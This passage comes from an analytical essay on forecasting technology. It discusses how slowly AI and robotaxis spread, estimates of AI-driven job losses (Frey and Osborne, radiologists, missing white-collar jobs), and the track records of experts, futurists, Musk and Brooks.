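Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests for help per mile, and that it expected further reductions. If the easy requests disappeared first, the work of helping the cars has fallen by less than the number of requests. Figures for the total hours of help per ride, over several years, would show how much the work has fallen.

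## Misjudging how fast a technology spreads and what it does to jobs

Even if robotaxis never needed human help, they would still take years to replace most private cars. Forecasters often overlook this because most AI news comes from laboratories, where much changes in a few months, and they expect transport, office work and employment to change at the same speed.

### Brooks's four time scales

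In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separated four processes that people tend to confuse.

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Neural networks, from the first models in 1943 to accurate image labelling in 2012 |
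| Publicity | Months | AI agents, which went from no bus advertisements in San Francisco in mid-2025 to dominating them a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | The Linux operating system, begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012 |
| Change to the whole economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

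Forecasters go wrong when they use the speed of research to predict the speed of deployment, or the reverse. Brooks says that once a laboratory technology works, researchers produce a major variation on it about every six months. It would be a mistake to expect hospitals to change that often, or to conclude from how little they have changed that research has stalled.

Brooks's durations are less reliable than his distinction. He chose the examples himself, and the durations depend on the end date chosen. Microsoft, for example, sold a competing operating system, so it was bound to adopt Linux late, whereas many websites ran on Linux within about ten years of its start.

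A reader of the post asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about every technology in his examples. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that the cycles are shortening, but only measurements can show whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did.

### Why machines spread slowly

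The simplest reason technologies spread slowly is that existing equipment lasts a long time. In his MIT Technology Review essay, Brooks pointed out that many cars bought in 2017 would probably still be on the road in 2040. Americans own about 260 million cars and buy roughly 15 million new ones a year. If every new car sold from tomorrow drove itself and replaced an old one, about 71% of cars would still need a driver after five years, and replacing the whole fleet would take about 17 years.

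This limit is weaker for taxis. Waymo's figures for February 2026 imply that each of its cars covered about 1,300 miles a week, nearly six times as far as an ordinary American car. At that rate, about 45 million robotaxis could cover the distance that 260 million cars do now, and carmakers sell that many cars in three years. More would be needed, because many people travel at the same times of day. Even so, most journeys could become driverless long before most cars do.

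Some buildings and machines last longer than cars. Brooks lived in a building from 1904 and has seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. The US Air Force expects to fly B-52 bombers built by 1962 until at least 2040. Owners have already paid for what they have, so a replacement has to be enough of an improvement to justify its full price.

Some inventions only become practical after another technology arrives. In 1985 Brooks and a team in Toulouse independently published a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks says that hundreds of people spent the next 20 years trying to make such mapping practical. The camera-based version became practical on a large scale only when cheap graphics chips arrived, and demand from AI drove their production.

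The best-known study of slow spread is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of computers with electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that drove every machine through belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange machines in the order of production. That often required a new building, so owners whose old factories still worked had good reason to wait.

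### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the checklist for journalists, make the strongest general case for slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Drawing on David's history, they note that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too.

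It starts from the point that a better AI method has no economic effect until someone builds a product with it and people change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit, which is set by safety where mistakes are dangerous. For example, the hospital software company Epic sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

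Elsewhere, AI spreads no faster than organisations can learn. Much of what a company's staff know is not written down, so an AI product often has to improve through use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each company. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economy would change gradually even if research became arbitrarily fast.

The online reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of the argument that AI will spread slowly, but accuses *AI as Normal Technology* of using it to play down AI's impact. This is partly unfair, because the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and both had large impacts. However, such a broad definition makes the paper's position hard to refute, because many different futures would count as normal, and "decades" is too vague a timescale to test. A testable version might be that AI will assist with less than 20% of US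 working hours in 2030.

In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that people don't necessarily integrate a tool as soon as they have access to it. They also say they struggle to find common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon surpasses people, because the two sides have different views of how technology changes society.

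How fast AI spreads depends heavily on whether it can reorganise work itself, which an electric motor could not. AI agents can already do some of this in software, where mistakes are easy to catch, but that is weak evidence that they could do it in hospitals.

### Trying AI and depending on it

Surveys now show in some detail how Americans use generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. The most useful ones measure the number of users separately from the amount of use. The first row below comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey.

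| Measure, for US workers aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all working hours in which it helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all working hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Nearly half of workers use AI, and it saves about 2% of working time. A journalist could truthfully use either figure in a headline. Both have risen by more than a third in less than two years.

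The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but the figures only slightly support this. If users work average hours, AI helped a weekly user with about 5.8 hours of a 40-hour week in 2024 and 6.4 hours in 2026. The time saved per user stayed at a little over two hours. Most of the growth therefore came from new users. Newcomers may use AI less, which would hide larger gains among experienced users. Workers also estimated the savings themselves, and METR's trial of coding tools showed that such estimates can be very wrong.

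AI use is also spread thinly across occupations and tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. The share of individual tasks in those occupations for which at least half of workers use AI is below 3%.

Habits may be changing quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The results come from one polling series and include personal use, but the table ends in June, so it could miss most of this rise.

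The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys of AI use at work and finds that two show a continued rise towards 50%, while the third shows a fall. Results also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 18% of US firms in a Census Bureau survey had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers in another survey were using generative AI for their jobs. Both figures can be right, because most firms are small and employees can use a chatbot without their employer adopting AI.

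Short-term changes in a single survey can mislead sceptics and enthusiasts alike. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited a fall of one percentage point in a Census Bureau measure to argue that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI use at work rose from 37% to 41% that quarter and reached 45% by the following spring.

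About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that many people use AI only occasionally. The difference in price helps explain why AI spread faster, but doesn't change the fact that it did. The second objection is stronger, but the estimate they cited, that AI use accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, is out of date. The latest figure is 6.3%.

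By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans in one survey used generative AI. That is deployment at scale, much sooner than the 20 years Brooks allows for software. His figure may still prove right for rebuilding businesses around generative AI, which is slower. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they worked with colleagues.

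A reader can distinguish trying a tool from depending on it by asking what its users would do if it stopped working for a month. An employee who would go back to writing her own emails has adopted AI but does not depend on it. A company depends on AI if it no longer employs anyone who can do the work itself.

### Can Amara's law be tested?

According to Amara's law, people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. This appears to reconcile the optimists with the sceptics. Brooks illustrates the law with GPS. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to guide weapons, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it in war in 1991. Today GPS also guides aircraft and helps to synchronise the electricity grid, uses its designers had not imagined.

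As it stands, the law cannot be proved wrong, because it leaves the length of the long run undefined, a problem Brooks himself raises. If a technology disappoints, its supporters can say that the long run has not arrived yet, and if it succeeds, they can say that the long run has begun.

A testable version of the law needs dates and a record of what people expected. For example, a researcher could collect forecasts of how many people would use various technologies after 5 years and after 25. If the law holds, most of the 5-year forecasts should be too high and most of the 25-year forecasts too low. The GPS story doesn't test the law, because Brooks gives no early forecast to compare with the result.

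The researcher would also have to choose the technologies before knowing how they turned out. People looking for examples of Amara's law naturally think of technologies that eventually succeeded and leave out ones like Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at very high speed. Brooks notes that every company formed to commercialise it has shut down, so even modest long-term forecasts for it now look too high. Other forecasts contradict the law's first half by being too low in the short run, as Cotra's was for the length of tasks that AI could complete by the end of 2026.

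Amara's law is therefore most useful as a reminder that the same forecast can overestimate a technology's effects at one date and underestimate them at another. It is not a reason to move any particular forecast earlier or later.

### From automated tasks to lost jobs

A forecaster can be right about how fast AI will spread and still be wrong about how many jobs it will eliminate. The most famous estimate is by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who wrote in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation (a probability of at least 70%), "perhaps" within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether computers could do every task in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required.

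The probabilities are estimates of whether automating a job would be technically possible. Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. The MarketWatch story that Brooks attacked may also have turned a 95% chance that machines could do a job into the loss of 95% of the jobs. Frey and Osborne gave landscaping and groundskeeping workers a 95% chance of being automatable, and the story has the number of workers falling from one million to 50,000, a drop of exactly 95%.

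In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had rated bookkeeping clerks 98% likely to be automatable, but about three quarters of these clerks did some teamwork or dealt with people face to face. Using a survey of individual workers' tasks, Arntz and colleagues estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

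The lower figure is better evidence about what workers do, but it is no better as a forecast of technology, because Arntz and colleagues took their view of what computers could do from Frey and Osborne. Both studies treated creative and social work as hard to automate, yet chatbots now write advertisements and answer customers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who generally expect gradual change, acknowledge substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

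Neither study includes demand. If AI removes a share *s* of the work needed for each unit of output, employment stays the same when output grows by

> *s* / (1 − *s*)

| Share of the work that AI removes | Growth in output needed to keep every job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Employment can therefore grow in an occupation that AI has partly automated, if lower prices or an ageing population create enough extra work. But the amount of extra work needed rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. Machines have long created as many jobs as they destroyed, which is good evidence about the cases at the top of the table but much weaker evidence about those at the bottom.

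### The radiologist forecast

Radiology shows that automating a task doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down (Smith, 2025, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*).

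The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are still in demand. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average pay in the United States was $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects radiology employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

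The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was within his expertise when he predicted that AI would take over diagnosing scans without human help. His advice to stop training radiologists also depended on hospitals, patients and the rest of a radiologist's job, which were outside his expertise.

The prediction was too early but right about the direction of change. AI can now be more reliable than a skilled radiologist on certain kinds of image. But the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that it still makes some mistakes a person would not, so radiologists have to evaluate its decisions.

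Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad for anyone who took it in 2016. A doctor who began radiology training that year would have qualified in the early 2020s and entered a well-paid profession with plenty of work. Hinton might still be right about the later part of that doctor's career, which could last into the 2050s.

The employment figures do not show that AI created work for radiologists. The experts CNN interviewed attributed the growth to greater use of scans and an ageing population, and hospitals might have needed even more radiologists without AI. The figures do refute the forecast that the profession would be obsolete by now, but they cannot show whether it would survive an AI that reads every kind of scan reliably and needs no checking.

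### The missing white-collar jobs

Evidence of a wider effect on employment has begun to appear in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if earlier growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, add that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had stopped hiring people but mostly had not dismissed existing staff.

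The 1.5 million figure is the difference between actual employment and an extrapolated trend, so it depends on which years are used to calculate the trend. Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had estimated twice that number earlier in the year.

| Years used for the trend | Jobs missing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2005 to 2019 | 1.5 million |
| 2010 to 2019 | About 2.3 million |
| 2015 to 2019 | About 3 million |

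The middle figure follows from data in Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The longest period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers the trend and narrows the gap. The estimates also seem to cover slightly different groups of industries.

*Three Million Missing Jobs* argues that an after-effect of the pandemic should be fading, whereas the gap between employment and its trend is widening. The widening is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trend grows by 1.9% a year. If employment stayed flat, the gap would widen by about that much every year, whatever the original cause. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by early 2026. That fall, plus about 6% of missing growth over the same period, accounts for the whole gap of 8%.

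In Levanon's breakdown, the information sector, the closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the missing jobs. Banking, insurance, consulting and administrative support account for most of the rest. This is a better answer to the claim that technology companies are just correcting their excessive hiring in 2021 and 2022.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the initial slowdown, because employment peaked in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, before any employer could have reorganised work around it. But if employers turned all of the 2.2% of working time that AI now saves into fewer jobs, the loss would be about 3.5 million of roughly 160 million jobs. AI could therefore be responsible for much of the recent shortfall, but higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, which the report also mentions, better explain the initial slowdown.

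Comparing jobs that use AI heavily with jobs that don't is a better way to look for a cause. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. We would expect this if AI were doing junior employees' routine work, but these industries may differ from the rest in other ways.

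*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on employment. It did find slower wage growth in the occupations where people used AI most, especially among low-paid workers. The paper measures AI use only from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and its data end before 2026. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 Atlanta Fed working paper also found that job losses across the economy would remain limited in the near term.

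Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced some hiring of junior office workers. They do not support attributing all 1.5 million missing jobs to AI, or concluding from the lack of mass layoffs that it has had no effect.

### What a job-loss figure counts

Forecasts of job losses are hard to compare because they count different things. Greathouse (2026), in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*, cites an International Labour Organization study of workers whose occupations generative AI could affect. The consultancy McKinsey estimates how many people will have to change occupation in *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advertising site, forecasts unemployment.

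| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 47% of US jobs (Frey and Osborne) | Jobs in occupations that computers could probably take over |
| 9% of US jobs (Arntz and colleagues) | The same, judged from individual workers' tasks |
| One in four workers worldwide (ILO) | People in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI |
| 11 million US workers, or 6 to 16 million (Ramírez and colleagues) | People in declining occupations who may need a different one within a decade |
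| 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points by 2040 (Indeed Hiring Lab) | The rise in the US unemployment rate |

Only the last row is about people without work. The ILO expects AI to change most of the exposed jobs rather than replace them, and McKinsey thinks the economy could create more jobs than automation removes. A headline can also make a scenario sound like a forecast. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined for the US job market.

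The forecasters disagree about whose jobs are at risk. The job site Indeed expects AI's effects to be almost entirely in well-paid office work. McKinsey, whose forecast also covers other kinds of automation, expects more than 70% of declining employment to be in the lower-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. A government that planned retraining around one of these forecasts could miss most of the workers at risk in the other.

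## How well forecasters have done, and in which direction they err

When forecasters disagree, as McKinsey and Indeed do about whose jobs are at risk, a reader usually has to choose between them before the results are in. It seems sensible to trust whoever has more expertise, a better method or less to gain. Past forecasters' records show how much each of these helps, and whether the dates they predict tend to be too early or too late.

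### Experts and outsiders

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared experts with non-experts across the 95 dated predictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection and, as Armstrong and colleagues report, found no visible difference. Excluding dates after 2100, the predictions of human-level AI had a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. With that much spread, each group's root-mean-square error must be at least 26 years, whatever the right date turns out to be.

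More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come, so forecasters tend to say "in about twenty years" no matter when they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

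Studies of expert judgement suggest a reason for these poor results. Experts do well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts, and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may have to wait a lifetime to find out.

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop had plenty of feedback, but only on building computers and programs. They were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving it until it worked. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that they mistook language and abstraction for problems of the same kind. Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, also reasoned from past cases, but he used AI's own short history, in which early successes had led to grand claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He was largely right about the period that followed, and the experts were wrong.

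This does not make outsiders more reliable, since Armstrong and colleagues think most outsiders' predictions fail. In 1965 there were only a few signs that Dreyfus might be an exception, such as his knowledge of current AI work and his willingness to make testable claims. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that an outsider's prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, and checking whether it still seems convincing. If it doesn't, the reader was probably impressed by the person rather than the argument.

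### The planning fallacy

The Dartmouth organisers were also predicting how much they themselves would get done in a summer, and people predict their own work badly even when they know the subject. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, although they know that similar projects have overrun. In an experiment published in 1994, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, but took 56. Their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days.

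The mistake comes from imagining a project step by step. A robot maker can list the parts to order and the software to write, but can't foresee that a supplier will go bankrupt. The remedy is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The forecaster finds out how often those cases succeeded, then adjusts that rate for anything that is really different this time. People find this easier with other people's work. Armstrong and colleagues note that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it.

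The hard part is choosing the class. At the start of 2026 Waymo was promising to add five cities to its existing five within the year. A sceptic could have started from car and technology executives' forecasts of driverless cars, of which 18 out of 18 had failed. An optimist could have started from Waymo's own promises of new cities for 2025, when, as Brooks records, it promised two and delivered both. A simple rule for small samples, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success as

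> (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

This gives 5% from the executives' record and 75% from Waymo's. By mid-September Waymo had public riders in 15 cities, so its record was the better guide. It was also more relevant because Waymo was promising to extend a working service to more places, while the executives had promised one that did not yet exist.

A company's record can mislead too, because a company that can carry out its plans may still change them. In the same January review, Brooks wrote that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, was careful about its promises, and he thought its plan for weekly tourist flights to the edge of space might succeed by 2028. Later that month, Blue Origin paused those flights for two years to concentrate on landing people on the Moon.

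### Does a commercial motive matter?

Waymo and the executives all had something to gain from optimistic forecasts, so motive alone cannot explain why their records differ. The most detailed count of forecasts by one person with such a motive is Greenberg and M.'s *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. They found 43 predictions by Musk with a stated or implied deadline that had passed. Seven of them (16%) had come true on time.

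Musk has said that he generally aims for dates he has an even chance of meeting. If each of the 43 predictions had an even chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance of seven or fewer successes would be about one in 220,000. The predictions are not fully independent, because one delay at Tesla can make several of them fail, but the shortfall is much too large for bad luck to explain. His forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning that his stated probabilities do not match how often the events happen.

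The count may somewhat understate Musk's accuracy. Greenberg and M. left out anything Musk could make true just by deciding to do it, which removes some easy successes. Journalists may also write more about his failures, making them easier to find. To guard against this, Greenberg and M. published an early version and asked readers for predictions they had missed, but the replies hardly changed the result. The 16% also treats a prediction that came true a year late the same as one that never came true, so it is a good reason to distrust Musk's dates but a weaker reason to doubt that the products will ever exist.

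Their figures also allow a rough test of why Musk predicts early dates. If he does it mainly to sell cars or attract investors, his predictions should be much more accurate on subjects where he has nothing to sell.

| Subject of the prediction | Predictions | True on time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and cars, SpaceX, Neuralink, the Boring Company, Twitter/X | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| Society, COVID, AI and other subjects | 10 | 2 | 20% |

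Musk did almost as badly. Ten predictions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of motive, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that he is overconfident about most things. A reader who knows that a forecaster has a product to sell should therefore check the forecaster's record before deciding how much to discount the forecast.

### Methods that went with accuracy

Dan Luu compared how futurists made their forecasts. Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people for their successes or failures, and found that every one had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. For comparison, Luu picked some accurate forecasters from memory. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft, whose predictions were too loosely dated to score but were strikingly accurate about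 which technologies would matter.

The inaccurate futurists typically applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or environmental collapse, to subjects they knew little about, and they rarely examined their mistakes. The accurate forecasters knew one field deeply and tended to learn from their errors. This contrast is plausible but hard to prove because of how Luu chose the accurate group. Someone who tries to remember accurate forecasters will not think of well-informed people who were wrong, such as the Dartmouth organisers, who knew their field as deeply as anyone.

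Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, takes a more favourable view. He asked the research firm Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their science fiction rather than for having been right. Arb used only their non-fiction, and Karnofsky considered only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground.

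Karnofsky has a stake in this result, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a poor record for futurists would give people a reason to ignore him. The scores also depend on interpretation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years, and Arb marked this as wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew in 1957. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people, since the passage is about an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon.

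The scores look more consistent than they are:

| Forecaster | How far ahead | Correct | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku | Mostly decades | 3% | Luu |
| Robert Heinlein | 30 years or more | About 35% | Arb Research |
| Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, *The Year 2000* | About 30 years | About 45% | A 2002 study |
| Isaac Asimov | 30 years or more | About 50% | Arb Research |
| State of AI Report | One year | 48% | Its own authors |

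The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Its score is almost the same as Asimov's, but he was predicting half a century ahead, which is far harder than predicting the next year. Arb tried to allow for difficulty by rating it from 1 to 5, but the ratings again relied on the scorers' judgement.

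Karnofsky argues that an overconfident forecaster can still be worth reading. On one reading of their book, Kahn and Wiener wrote as though they were 90% to 95% sure of their predictions, but they were right less than half the time. Someone who gave each of their confident predictions roughly a 50% chance would have been well informed about the year 2000.

### Clarke's law and forecasts that were too cautious

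Clarke, one of Karnofsky's three writers, also produced the best-known warning against caution. He wrote that an elderly scientist, which in physics meant anyone over thirty, is very probably wrong to call something impossible. Brooks quotes this warning, but the same law also holds that an elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right.

The law is about what is possible, not when it will happen. Clarke's own dates were often far too early. In 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, and in 1960 he imagined fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. The law also rests on memorable cases. People remember the scientist who said that rockets could never work in space, but forget the many who rightly rejected perpetual motion machines.

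A forecasting tournament gives better evidence, because the participants state probabilities in advance on questions someone else chose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes one from 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, including four about AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

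| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% is not necessarily a mistake, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 times. But well-calibrated forecasters would rarely see four such surprises out of four. The rapid improvement of language models led to all four surprises, so they are more like one large error about AI than four separate ones.

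The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', but perhaps only because the experts expected faster progress in general. That expectation made them less accurate on green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

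Individual participants did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such formulas, so these results do not show that a formula would have predicted the Olympiad result. They do give forecasters good reason to explain any departure from a trend.

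Another group of experts was too cautious more recently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The website aigazine gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. There are seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year after the panel's report appeared.

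A single event cannot show that 20% was the wrong number, but it points in the same direction as the tournament. Armstrong and colleagues suggest why such dates are hard to predict. They distinguish goals that people can reach through hard work and money ("grind") from goals that need a new idea, and give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of the second kind. AI may have blurred this distinction, because a company with enough computers can now pay for far more attempts to find the idea.

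Murphy and colleagues also note that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' statements about imminent superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). A reader who relied on the panel and ignored the companies because they had something to sell would have been too cautious about mathematics. But superintelligence has not arrived, so the companies' larger claim is still unproven.

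### Researchers' moving dates

AI researchers' median forecasts moved by more than a decade between 2022 and 2023. The research group AI Impacts surveys researchers on when machines will outperform people at every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the automation of all human labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

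Good forecasters change their forecasts in response to new evidence, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so the change doesn't by itself show an error. But forecasters should move their dates earlier about as often as later, because if they could tell that next year's estimate would be earlier, they should already have moved this year's. A long series of changes to earlier dates would therefore suggest a bias towards caution, but one large change is only weak evidence of it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

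The exact years are unreliable. Asking for the same forecast in a different way, such as for a probability instead of a year, can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the answers changed between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 answers also put the automation of all labour 69 years after machines outperform people at every task, a gap about as long as AI has existed as a field. Employers would take some time to adopt the machines, but a gap that large suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording of each question without comparing their answers.

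### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's predictions of 1 January 2018 are a test of one well-informed sceptic. Most put an event "no earlier than" a certain year. A few give a deadline, and he labelled some "not in my lifetime", which for this purpose means not before 2050. Brooks judges each outcome himself.

His reviews of January and July 2026 comment on 25 dates that events have settled or that he considers settled. The table scores his forecasts exactly as worded, so "no earlier than 2027" is right if the event does not happen before 2027, however much later it happens. The table counts the disputed 2032 taxi forecast as too pessimistic because San Francisco already has driverless taxis.

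| Subject | Right | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Robots and AI | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Human spaceflight | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 3 | 1 |

Some of the 21 forecasts could still turn out wrong, because Brooks judged them correct before their deadlines. Three run until the end of 2027, and his forecast that no Hyperloop will operate runs until 2050.

Brooks's score of 21 out of 25 is excellent, but most of it comes from the form of his forecasts. He was right in 19 of the 20 cases where he said something would not happen before a certain date, but in only two of the five where he said something would happen by a certain date. A "no earlier than" forecast can't be marked wrong for being too optimistic, because it stays true even if the event never happens. Brooks's own comments show that at least six of his correct forecasts were poor guides to timing.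 For instance, he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Some people called this pessimistic in 2018, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he now calls the forecast "probably wildly optimistic".

Even a well-known sceptic therefore expected most of these technologies too soon, and Brooks agrees that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He closed seven more dates in July 2026. Six were "no earlier than" dates and count as right. In the seventh, he predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would take place more than once a week by 2026. That prediction failed, although he introduced it as one of two that events had proved correct.

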